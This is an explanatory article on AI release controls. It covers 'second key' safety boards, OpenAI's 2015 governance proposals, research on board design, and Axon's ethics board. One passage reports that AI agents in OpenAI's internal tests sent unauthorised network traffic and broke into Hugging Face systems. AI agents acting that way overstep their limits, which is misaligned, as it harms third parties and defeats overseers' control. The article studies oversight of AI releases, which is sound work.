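# Safety boards and "second key" release controls at AI developers

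## What is a "second key" for releasing AI systems?

In October 2015, Sam Altman suggested to Elon Musk that the AI laboratory they were planning, which became OpenAI, should have a small Safety Board as the "'second key' for releasing anything that could be dangerous". The phrase appears in *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*, a list of documents from the 2026 court case between the two men.

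A second key is a second approval that an AI system needs before release, given by someone other than the team that built it. The team usually wants to launch the system, but the second approver can refuse. A release gate is a broader term for any review that a model must pass before deployment, whoever makes the decision. A company can have a release gate without a second key, for instance if the executive pushing for the launch also signs off on the review.

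### The two-person rule

The image of a second key comes from nuclear weapons, which nobody may use or even handle alone. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) describes the aim as preventing a lone individual from performing a wrong act or an unauthorised procedure on a weapon. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* has a similar definition that also covers other "crucial" assets. The best-known form is used in American missile silos. *Two-man rule*, an online reference article from President and the Bomb, explains that a launch takes two keys, and that the locks are too far apart for one person to turn both keys within a short time.

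The US Air Force's two-person rule requires each member of the pair to be certified as personally reliable, be trained, know the safety requirements of the task and be able to spot a wrong act promptly. Anyone who spots one must stop it immediately. Guards who control entry to a restricted zone may not pair up with the people working inside it. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper, even if that person touches nothing. Deviations are allowed only if the weapon's own safety rules permit them or in an emergency, which does not include an exercise, that immediately threatens people or the security of the weapon.

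The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes the President as the sole authority for using US nuclear weapons and the two-person rule as a procedure at lower levels. The officers with the keys check that an order is genuine, but not whether it is wise. A safety board of the kind Altman had in mind would have to judge whether releasing an AI system is wise, so his second key is more ambitious than the nuclear one.

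A second key for AI releases is also harder to build than one for missiles. A missile crew checks whether the code in the order matches one from a sealed envelope, but there is no such code for an AI model. Testers can report that a model failed to write a working cyberattack in a hundred attempts, but they can't report what a million users will get out of it, so two competent board members can read the same results and disagree.

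A missile can't launch until both officers turn their keys, but a finished AI model already runs on the company's servers, and an engineer with the right permissions could release it to the public. The second key is therefore usually a rule in a policy, contract or bylaws, and it works only if people obey it. A company could use software to help enforce the rule. For example, Amazon's cloud service lets customers require some number of a named group of approvers to agree before a protected operation will run.

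A missile launches once, but a company releases a model, then a faster version, then the same model with access to a web browser or with looser filters. Any of these later releases can bring a danger that the first did not, so whoever writes the rule has to decide which releases need the second key.

### Four powers a board can hold

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 1 June. In May, its testers find that the model can break into common business software with very little human help. Most members of the company's safety board think the launch is unwise. What happens next depends on the board's powers.

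If the board can only advise, it writes to the chief executive and recommends against the launch. The chief executive can disagree and launch on 1 June without breaking any rule.

A safety board that can only delay a launch might, for example, postpone it for thirty days while an outside security firm repeats the tests. The delay provides more information and gives worried employees or customers time to object. After thirty days, the company can launch regardless of what the firm finds.

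A board with the power to require safeguards accepts that a model will be released but can set conditions on how. It might require a filter that blocks requests for attack code, and identity checks on customers who need such code for legitimate security work. The company releases the model once it has met these conditions.

A board with a veto can stop the launch. The model stays unreleased until the board changes its mind, and the chief executive cannot override the veto without changing the board.

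These powers are harder to separate in practice. A delay that the board can renew without limit is effectively a veto, and so is a demand for a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. Advice can also stop a launch if the chief executive fears that the letter will leak. A veto, meanwhile, has little force if the directors expect to lose their seats for using it. Still, only the veto is a second key by the definition above, because under the other powers the company is eventually allowed to go ahead without the board's consent.

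### What counts as a release

People get access to a model in stages, and some of them are the developer's own employees, although the word "release" suggests a single public launch day.

Internal deployment comes first, when employees use the model to write code, run experiments and help train or test other models, sometimes before its own training has finished. A limited partner test gives access to a small number of outside firms or researchers, usually under contract. With a paid interface or a public chatbot, users send requests to the company's servers and get answers back, but the model stays on those servers. Publishing open weights gives outsiders the most access. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards.

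The company can take back much more at some of these stages than at others. A paid interface is fairly easy to reverse, because the company can switch it off, block a customer or add a filter within hours. But it cannot recover attack code or laboratory instructions that a user has already copied, and switching off gets more expensive as customers build their own products on the service. A partner test is even easier to end, because there are few partners and the company knows who they are. If a partner holds its own copy of the weights, though, keeping them contained depends on that partner's security. Open weights cannot be recalled, because the company can delete only its own copy.

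Internal deployment can do lasting harm, even though it looks the safest because the company keeps the off switch. An AI agent, which takes actions on a computer with little supervision, can delete data, send it outside the company or put a flaw into software the company goes on using, and switching the model off does not undo this. Thieves can also steal the weights long before any customer sees the product, and a theft is as hard to reverse as an open release.

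If a board's approval is required only at public launch, the model may already have been in use inside the company for months without the board having any say. The late timing also hurts the board's judgement of the launch, because by the last week the company has a date, a marketing plan and waiting customers, and a refusal would disrupt far more than it would have at the start. A board that wants to cover risks that arise before launch needs the power to block internal deployment, or training itself.

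### Who decides, and on what papers

A large developer typically puts a new model through several levels of review. A test team first tries to elicit dangerous behaviour, for example by asking the model for help with a biological weapon or having it try to break into a practice network. An internal group of senior staff, which OpenAI calls its Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results and the planned safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or another executive acting on their behalf, decides whether to release the model. A committee of the board of directors oversees management. It may only receive a report, or it may have power to intervene; OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, can halt a release. Finally, the full board can overrule management and dismiss the chief executive, though dismissal is a drastic response to a disagreement about one product.

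Everyone below the chief executive in this chain reports to that person, so a "no" from the review group is advice unless the company's rules give it more force. The directors above do not work for the chief executive, but they depend on management to tell them what is coming.

Sometimes management does not tell the board about a launch, and a board cannot use any of its powers, even the power to advise, on a launch it has not heard about. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She is not a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

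A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The developer writes its own framework and can change it unless a law or an agreement prevents this.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in the framework, that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. One threshold might be the point at which a model gives a person without scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. Because the level is set in advance, staff in launch week have to establish whether the model has reached it rather than debate whether the model is too dangerous.

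A system card is a developer's report on a particular model, with safety test results and a description of the safeguards. For most outsiders, it is the main evidence of what happened inside the company. Developers normally publish the card with the model, after they have decided to release it.

### Why a company would bind itself, and why the binding may give way

One reason for a company to give someone the power to stop its products is that its founders do not entirely trust each other, so each accepts limits on their own power in order to limit the others'. According to Gold and Delouya's *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026), Altman testified that he and his co-founders believed no one person should be in charge of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches human ability in any subject. Emails from 2017 partly support his account. In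 one, reproduced in PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*, Zilis told Musk that for two other founders the "non-negotiable" was an "ironclad agreement" that nobody would have absolute control of AGI.

Donors, customers and prospective employees also want reassurance. They cannot inspect a model, but they can ask who is able to stop its release. Law may also play a part. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which are harder to drop than promises on a website.

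Commercial pressure is also a reason for managers to bind themselves in advance. They know that in launch week the revenue will be certain and the harm speculative, so they can decide months earlier, before they have anything to sell, what they will refuse to ship.

A sceptic expects the same commercial pressure to override a second key, and OpenAI is the obvious example. A December 2015 draft of its mission statement, quoted by PC Gamer, describes a laboratory "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". OpenAI says that by early 2017 its research had led it to conclude that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. Altman argued at the trial that only a for-profit structure could raise that much, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Investors who put in billions expect products. They can see that a month's delay hurts the accounts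 and lets a rival go ahead, but they can't see an accident that the delay prevented.

The company also tends to control the rule that binds it. It can amend the safety framework, replace directors who object, or classify a new model as a minor update that needs no review. A remark Altman made about Musk supports this argument. Gold and Delouya report him saying that, in his experience with start-ups, leaders rarely give up power over a successful company.

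Some testimony suggests that an executive tried to get round a gate of this kind. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no". This account comes from Harrison Dupré (2026), *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, which relies on another outlet's report of the deposition. No court has ruled on whether Murati is right, since the jury rejected Musk's case because he had brought it too late. If she is right, the episode supports the sceptic, but not entirely, because a rule has some force if an executive has to claim legal clearance to avoid it.

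In *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Tasha McCauley, another former OpenAI director, treats the failures of OpenAI's internal governance as a reason for governments to regulate advanced AI more strictly. She argues that it is "very suboptimal" for a single chief executive to end up making such decisions when the public good is at stake.

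## What did the 2015 plans for OpenAI propose?

In 2015, Altman made Musk three different proposals for who should have the final say over OpenAI's most dangerous work. In June he suggested a group of five prominent people. By October he wanted a Safety Board whose first members would be Musk and himself, and by November he wanted OpenAI's whole board of directors to decide.

The emails are public because of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Some became trial exhibits, and OpenAI had already published others in its defence. Both sides chose emails that helped their case, so there may be others on the subject that neither wanted to show.

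### June: five people for the unclear cases

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should therefore do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes this email and the fuller plan that Altman sent on 24 June.

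The June plan started with seven to ten researchers. A foundation would own what they built and use it "for the good of the world". When it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Someone else would eventually run the team, and Altman thought this person "probably shouldn't be on the governance board".

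The part of the plan closest to a second key is the exclusion of the laboratory's head from the group, which separates the people who judge the technology from the person who builds it. But the holder of a second key reviews a release that someone else has already approved, and these five would have made the decision themselves. They would also have decided on uses in general, such as whether to license a system to a government. Altman treated open-source publication, the hardest kind of release to reverse, as a matter for "an ongoing conversation" and did not say that the five would decide it.

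The group also depended on someone bringing it the unclear cases. If the researchers thought a use was obviously good, the five might never hear of it. Altman did ask Musk to visit about once a month to talk to the team about its progress, which would have given one member some direct knowledge of the work.

To reduce commercial pressure, Altman proposed giving the researchers a competitive salary and a stake in YC, so their financial gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". Researchers who earn nothing extra from launching a system have less reason to argue for the launch.

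Musk replied that night, "Agree on all." His reply covered the governance group, the pay scheme, recruitment and a planned public letter on AI regulation, so it is weak evidence that he had thought hard about any one of them. The 2015 emails in the archive do not show that Gates, Omidyar or Moskovitz had agreed to serve.

### October: the Safety Board

The October email, which became exhibit 7 at the trial, was largely about money. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk and asked whether he could donate another $30 million over five years. Altman hoped to secure Gates as a donor the following week. He doubted that Mark Zuckerberg would contribute, because Facebook had its own AI laboratory.

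In the same email, Altman proposed that he and Musk become the first two members of the Safety Board and perhaps add three more over the following year. Their second key would apply to anything that "could be dangerous".

That is a low bar, since a program that writes convincing scam emails could be dangerous, and so could much ordinary security software. Someone would have to decide which releases needed to go to the board, and whoever did so would have much of the board's power. The Verge's summary of the email, which quotes only short phrases, does not cover who would make that decision, how the board's members would vote or what would happen if the laboratory ignored them.

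The voting rule would have mattered a lot in the first year, when the board might have had only two members. If a release needed both votes, either man could have blocked it. If it needed only one, Altman could have approved releases by himself.

Altman was a poor candidate for a second approver because he was raising the laboratory's money, helping to recruit its staff and proposing its rules. In his favour, he was not going to write the code, and in June he had planned for someone else to run the team. Still, a founder who has promised donors and new staff an important laboratory has his own reasons to want its work released.

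Musk was less involved in the daily work, but in July 2016 he told the manager of his family office that he had "very little bandwidth to think about the company", in another email that The Verge lists. A second approver who is short of time may agree to whatever he is sent, or may delay harmless releases because he has not read the papers.

Musk answered the October proposal with "Let's discuss governance. This is critical." He added that he did not want to fund something that turned out to go in the wrong direction. In the lines The Verge quotes, he neither accepts nor rejects the Safety Board. A board limited to releases would have done little for his worry, because it could block the release of a dangerous system but could not tell the researchers to build a different one.

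### November: consent of the full board

On 20 November Altman sent Musk a version of the plan in more legal terms. The laboratory, which he called YC AI, would be a Delaware nonprofit with Musk, Altman and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever on its board. The board would elect "two other outsiders" by majority vote. Under the bylaws, the laboratory would need the board's consent to release "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Altman asked Musk whether the plan worked for him "at a high level".

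The plan no longer included a separate Safety Board, and Altman did not explain why. He may have thought that a five-person board of directors made a second body of five unnecessary. The board of directors would have had more power in one respect, since directors can dismiss a chief executive who ignores them. But directors also have to keep the organisation funded and staffed, so they would weigh a refusal against those needs, while a Safety Board would have been responsible only for safety.

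Altman also gave up the separation he had wanted in June, since Sutskever would both help build the technology and vote on releasing it. On a three-person board with majority voting, he and Altman could have approved a release over Musk's objection. Sutskever had not firmly joined at that point, and on 11 December, the day of the public launch, Musk was still asking whether he had given "a solid yes".

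Bylaws govern how directors and officers may act for the organisation, but in 2015 an individual researcher could release a good deal by posting a paper and some code online. Employment contracts would have covered those researchers. Because the employer enforces such contracts, they would not have helped much if the laboratory's own leaders wanted the release.

Musk replied within two hours that he wanted the laboratory to be independent of YC but supported by it, and that YC stock on top of a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". He wrote that a standard company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. Musk had agreed in June, when Altman offered YC shares as a solution to conflicts of interest. Both views of the shares are defensible, because they would not reward a researcher for launching a particular system but would give the researcher a stake in YC's other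 companies, some of which might want to use that system.

Musk's reply did not mention the consent clause, so we can't tell from it whether he wanted a veto over releases. He may have approved of the clause, or he may have seen no point in discussing a bylaw for a structure he wanted to change. OpenAI published the exchange in December 2024 as evidence that Musk had questioned the nonprofit form, and his reply supports that.

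### How the three versions differ

| | June | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Musk, Gates, Omidyar, Moskovitz and Altman | Altman and Musk, with three possible additions within a year | Musk, Altman and Sutskever, then two outsiders as well |
| What needs a decision | Uses whose benefit to the world is unclear | Release of anything that could be dangerous | Release of technology that might compromise humanity's safety |
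| Who chooses the members | Altman proposes all five | Altman proposes the first two; no known method for the rest | Altman proposes the first three; the board elects the outsiders |
| What makes it binding | The foundation owns the technology | No known mechanism | Bylaws and employment contracts |

Altman had a board of about five people in mind throughout, but the share of outsiders fell. His June plan gave three of the five seats to people with no role in setting up the laboratory. His November plan started with the founders and let them choose the outsiders, which makes it less likely that they would pick people who expected to say no.

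The range of releases that needed approval also narrowed between October and November. The October wording would clearly have covered, for example, a program that could break into ordinary business software. Under the November wording, a researcher could argue that break-ins at companies are a serious problem but don't threaten the safety of humanity, and release the program without asking for approval. The word "potentially" allows a more cautious interpretation, but Altman did not say who would decide how to interpret it.

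Only enforcement improved. Ownership by a foundation gives its leaders control of the technology but does not require them to consult anyone before each release. A bylaw could have required them to, if OpenAI had adopted it.

### Did the consent clause reach the founding documents?

OpenAI's eleven-page bylaws, adopted with effect from 4 January 2016, about six weeks after Altman's email, did not include the clause or any other rule on releasing technology. California's attorney general asked for a copy of the current bylaws with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017). OpenAI sent the January 2016 version in August 2017, so it had apparently not added the clause by amendment either. The directors could have adopted a similar rule in a separate resolution, but none is publicly known.

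The bylaws gave the board general control over all of the organisation's powers and activities, so the directors could have voted to stop any release they knew about. But a dangerous system could go out unless they stepped in, whereas Altman's proposal required their approval first. Each director had a right to inspect the organisation's books and records, but the bylaws did not require staff to warn the board of a launch. Zilis's testimony about the release of ChatGPT, if accurate, describes the kind of surprise release that a consent rule would have forbidden, at least for technology that met the rule's test.

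Under the rules on committees, the directors could give a committee made up only of directors nearly all of their own authority, but a committee that included outsiders could only make recommendations and carry out the board's decisions. To give outside experts on a separate Safety Board a veto, Altman would have had to make them directors or write a special rule for them.

The plans set more detailed controls on money. The directors had to review the top executives' pay and could withdraw approval of any grant. Once revenue reached $2 million, an audit committee would have to exclude all staff, including the chief executive, and anyone with a material financial interest in a firm doing business with OpenAI. These provisions apply while the organisation has to register and report in California, and they are fairly standard for charities there. But they show that the lawyers had a model for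 keeping insiders out of a sensitive decision and could have copied it for releases.

Even a consent clause would have been easy to remove. Only the organisation's members could amend the bylaws, and the members were the directors. They could also dismiss a fellow director without cause. The three directors OpenAI listed in August 2017 were Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark, who was also its president. The board did not include Sutskever or two outsiders. Any two of the three directors could therefore have deleted the rule or removed a colleague who insisted on it.

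It is not known whether the clause reached the employment contracts. On 22 November, two days after Altman's email, his co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk that new recruits would receive an offer letter, a second letter about YC shares, and an agreement on confidentiality, inventions and arbitration. Brockman's email, in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, does not mention board consent. A confidentiality agreement normally limits what an employee may publish without permission, but that permission usually comes from the employer rather than specifically from its board. The exhibits The Verge had listed by 1 May 2026 include neither a researcher's contract nor the bylaws.

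### A charter that favoured release

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, filed on 8 December 2015, committed the organisation to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "when applicable" allowed OpenAI to withhold some technology, but the certificate had no test for deciding when to do so and did not mention safety.

The Verge describes an exhibit as the articles filed on that date, but it quotes a purpose of ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and a promise to "distribute" the technology, and neither phrase is in the original. The exhibit was probably a later version, since Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argues for keeping OpenAI under nonprofit control, attributes the sentence about humanity to amended articles from April 2020. The change in wording matters here because a company cannot withdraw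 open-source code as it can a paid service.

In public, the founders stressed openness. OpenAI (2015) said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In 2016, OpenAI told the US tax authority that it intended to make its research freely available and share its software under open-source licences, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

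In private, OpenAI's founders expected to become more selective about what they shared. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who led the rival laboratory DeepMind, wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous". Musk passed the message on, and Sutskever answered that it would make sense to be less open as the laboratory got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". In March Brockman proposed telling a magazine that "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology", and Musk approved that too. Musk, Sutskever and Brockman all accepted that OpenAI would one day withhold something. None of them mentioned in these exchanges who would make that decision, although Altman had proposed an answer a few months earlier.

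When the founders returned to governance in 2017, they argued about control of the whole company. In negotiations over a for-profit version of OpenAI, Sutskever suggested three board seats for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman. Musk wanted to appoint four members. He accepted that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but said this would change quickly as the board grew to about twelve people. The emails in The Verge's list show that the other founders worried he would keep control permanently. A second approval for dangerous releases would not have settled that dispute, since whoever controlled the board could also have controlled the approval.

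### The DeepMind precedent

When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a promise of a comparable safeguard, an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Press accounts also describe a ban on military uses. Google did not publish the board's membership or rules, so it is unclear whether the board could veto anything. It reportedly met in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. DeepMind's leaders later spent years seeking a legal structure that would make them more independent of Google, but according to press reports, those talks had failed by 2021.

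A direct influence of the ethics board on Altman's Safety Board is plausible but undocumented. If the reports of the meeting are right, Musk would have known about the ethics board, and the October email followed within months. But none of the 2015 emails in the *OpenAI Email Archives* mentions the ethics board, and neither does The Verge's summary of the October exchange.

The emails document a rivalry with Google, which owned DeepMind, and Altman wanted someone to get ahead of it. In November 2015 Musk suggested naming the new laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He wanted to counter the danger he saw in that approach by spreading AI widely, and a board that withholds technology works against that goal.

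The two bodies also had different purposes. DeepMind's founders wanted protection from a parent company that might misuse their work, while Altman's board was supposed to restrain the laboratory he was founding. Google, as DeepMind's owner, could refuse it independence. OpenAI had no parent company in 2015, so its founders could have written the consent rule into the bylaws themselves.

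## What must a safety board have in order to stop a dangerous release?

A safety board can stop a dangerous release if the company must submit the release to it, its members can recognise the danger and are free to object, and the company cannot launch without their approval. If any of these conditions is missing, the company can bypass the board.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company has to make, from who appoints the members to how many must attend a vote. Its arguments draw on ordinary corporate practice and a handful of existing boards. Nobody can randomly assign safety boards to AI companies and compare the results, so the case for each condition rests mostly on argument and on what went wrong elsewhere.

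### Scope and information

A scope rule lists the decisions that must go to the board. The company can keep the product team from choosing what the board sees by setting triggers that leave little to judgement, such as any new model, any model that gains access to new tools, and any move from a partner test to public release.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a short published list of actions that an outside supervisor could halt. The list covers training runs above a stated amount of computing power, releases of models above a stated level of capability, and letting AI agents work outside a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). The paper calls for oversight to begin well before the release because earlier decisions, such as which incidents staff class as minor, can make the release inevitable. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing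 decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting more review.

A board also needs its own sources of information. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company might withhold or misrepresent facts, send them late, or hide important ones in long documents. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes a structure that banks and many other large companies use to manage risk. Product staff manage the risks of what they build, specialists in risk and law support and challenge them, and internal auditors check everyone's work and report to the board of directors rather than to management. A known weakness is that the risk specialists may not realise they see only what the product staff choose to show them.

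Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who test a model during training are often the people who built it. They want to ship it, so they may unintentionally play down a worrying result. Internal auditors could sit in on discussions of test results, interview staff, check whether the company follows its own safety framework, and give worried employees someone to talk to outside management. A safety board could rely on these auditors or have similar rights itself, including the right to see raw results and to question testers without their managers present.

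People can have the information and still not understand it. In May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in internal tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a scientific panel set up by the UN, the engineers did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. By then the agents had broken into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

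### Independence, competence and time

Members who depend on the chief executive for their seats or income have a reason to approve what the chief executive wants. Schuett and colleagues favour having a special committee choose the first members and the board choose their successors. They would not let a company remove a member over a decision it disliked. On funding, they point to Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays several years of the board's funding into a trust in advance, which makes it harder for Meta to use the budget as leverage.

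Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no developer pays its own supervisors. They take their test of independence from NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks safety-critical software.

Outsiders are more independent, but they know less about the company, and giving them access creates another security risk. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats the choice of auditor as a balance between independence and information security.

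Members also need the skill to understand the evidence. Schuett notes that few people seem to have expertise in both AI and auditing, and Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the people who can do the work have often worked for a developer or will later work for one.

None of the outside boards that Schuett, Reuel and Carlier looked at seemed to require full-time work. A member who works a few days a year can do little more than check that a summary makes sense. Full-time members could follow a model through months of testing, but they are expensive and hard to recruit.

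Even a full-time board can fall behind if the company builds models faster than anyone can check them. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, along with a rule on which checks must finish before the next step. They accept that a longer review is not always a better one. The warning sign is a developer that keeps starting new models before resolving findings about the last one.

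### A default of "no", and someone to enforce it

A rule can let a launch go ahead unless the board objects, or it can forbid the launch until the board approves. The two rules have the same effect when the board is informed and decisive, but not when members are absent, evenly split or still waiting for a test result. In those cases, requiring approval delays the launch and gives the team that wants it a reason to supply the missing evidence, while requiring an objection lets the model go out. Altman's November 2015 clause required approval, which is the safer default.

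The default also changes the effect of the voting rules. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board may be unable to act if a vote needs too large a majority or too many members present. Such a board would block harmless releases if every release needs its approval, and would let dangerous ones through if releases go ahead unless it objects.

A safety board also needs someone who can make the company obey its decisions. The engineers who can put a model online take orders from the chief executive, so a refusal needs support from people who don't take those orders. Directors can dismiss the chief executive, a regulator can impose penalties, and an outside party to a contract can sue. But Schuett and colleagues note that a company that defies a contractually binding board faces, at worst, liability for breaking the contract. A rich company in a hurry to release a model might choose to pay the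 damages.

Enforcers may also fail to use their powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore ask developers to show that someone has used the power to stop a release or tested it under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened.

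*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports board-level oversight of risk at only three of 12 developers. In most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to proceed. One exception was Naver, a South Korean internet company, whose framework leaves the final decision to the board or its risk committee. These findings concern written policies, and actual practice may be better or worse.

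### What a second reviewer adds: a worked example

The figures in this example are invented to show how the conditions interact. Suppose a company has an internal review group and a safety board, and either can stop a release. Each misses 20% of the dangerous releases it examines.

| Situation | Calculation | Dangerous releases that go out |
|---|---|---|
| Review group alone | 0.2 | 20% |
| Board added, with independent errors | 0.2 × 0.2 | 4% |
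| Board inherits the group's error in half the cases | 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) | 12% |
| Same board, but only 70% of releases reach it | 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6) | 14.4% |

If the board's errors are independent of the group's, the board catches 80% of the dangerous releases that the group missed. But the board may work from the group's evidence. If a test failed to reveal that a model could write attack code, both bodies will see the same reassuring result. If shared evidence misleads both bodies in half of the cases the group missed, the board catches only 40% of them, and 12% of all dangerous releases go out.

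If 30% of releases also bypass the board, the figure rises to 14.4%. The board then prevents just over a quarter of the failures the company would have had without it, even though its members are as good at their job as before.

The second review also means that more safe releases are wrongly held. If each body wrongly holds 5% of safe releases, the board sees every release, and its errors are independent of the group's, then both bodies approve 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of the safe ones. At least one body holds the other 9.75%, nearly twice as many as the group would hold alone.

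These percentages don't account for how common dangerous releases are or how much harm they would do. If 10 releases in 1,000 are dangerous, a fully independent board reduces the expected number that go out from 2 to 0.4, but it also wrongly holds about 47 more safe ones. Those extra holds could be justified if one dangerous release would help someone start an epidemic, but may not be if it would only produce some embarrassing headlines.

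The calculation also assumes that the releases that bypass the board are no more dangerous than the rest. A team that expects the board to refuse has a reason to call its launch a minor update, so the 30% that bypass the board could be more dangerous on average.

It also assumes that a refusal always stops the release. If management overrode half of the board's correct objections, the last figure in the table would rise from 14.4% to 17.2%.

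Finally, Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board. If the review group became less careful and missed 30% of dangerous releases, 21.6% of them would go out in the last situation (0.3 × 0.72), even if the company obeyed every board refusal. The company would have been slightly safer with a careful review group and no board.

### Should the board's decisions bind the company?

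Schuett, Reuel and Carlier expect boards with binding powers to be more effective and to make a company's commitment to safety more believable. They also expect many companies to refuse, and they think the law may limit how much power a company can give away. The only such board they found was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content moderation rather than product launches.

They describe a possible compromise in which the company's directors could override the safety board, but only with a majority as large as the safety board's own. If 80% of the safety board voted to block a model, 80% of the directors would have to vote to launch it. They also think an advisory board can have real influence, because it can publish its advice or its members can resign, and employees or shareholders may take its side.

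Rosenbacke and colleagues do not count advice as control. In their view, an evaluator with a desk in the company and the right to publish is still only an auditor, and the public needs to know who outside the company can stop something. In the short run, though, they would accept less than this argument seems to demand. They first want each developer to publish who can stop what, with binding powers to follow once enough developers have signed the same contract.

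Schuett's work on auditing relies on the directors' existing power to replace the chief executive. Internal auditors inform the directors but do not decide on releases. This avoids the legal problem of handing power to a new body, and it would help directors who want to intervene but don't know enough. It would do little if the directors wanted the launch as much as management did.

The evidence for this approach is thin. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation used the three-lines structure, but Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit itself. In one survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But this measures opinion, and managers who have just passed an audit may feel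 safer than they are.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 that could only advise. Axon picked the members, who included academics, a civil-liberties technologist and senior police officers, and planned two meetings a year.

For a while Axon often followed its AI ethics board's advice. In 2019 it agreed not to put facial recognition on its body cameras. It also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, which the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022) cites as evidence of the members' influence.

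In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of a Taser-armed drone, which police would have used only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. Policing Project later published the majority's reasons. The majority accepted that the drone could save lives but feared that police would misuse it, use force more often, and deploy it disproportionately against Black people and other marginalised groups.

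That month a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones for schools and other public places, a use the board had never reviewed. According to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board's former chair, Barry Friedman, had begged chief executive Rick Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, a step the board's operating principles required.

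Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June, and Axon paused the project the same day. Smith says in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) that he had wanted to start a public conversation, and he regrets that the members left before he could address their technical questions.

The resignations temporarily stopped the Taser drone project, which the vote had failed to do. In September 2022 Axon introduced a new advisory council, led by one of its own executives, and in July 2023 it bought a drone manufacturer. Axon said in its 2022–23 annual report that it had not shipped any Taser drones but was still exploring the idea.

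Facial recognition also returned in December 2025, when police in the Canadian city of Edmonton announced a limited trial of it on body cameras with Axon (Edmonton Police Service, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). Smith called the trial early-stage research rather than a product launch, while Friedman told the Associated Press that there had been too little public debate and expert vetting, as the Daily Herald reported.

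Axon's board had expertise and more than a year to consider the drone, but it could not make the company consult it about the new use or follow its advice. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop".

The comparison with AI developers fails on timing. Axon announced a product that Friedman thought was at least a couple of years away, so a public protest could still affect it. An AI developer can announce a finished model and release it the same morning, leaving board members to resign after the launch. Axon's critics also had an easy case to explain, because most people can picture an armed drone in a school. Few could judge whether a test had measured a language model's skill at hacking.

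### Data monitoring committees in clinical trials

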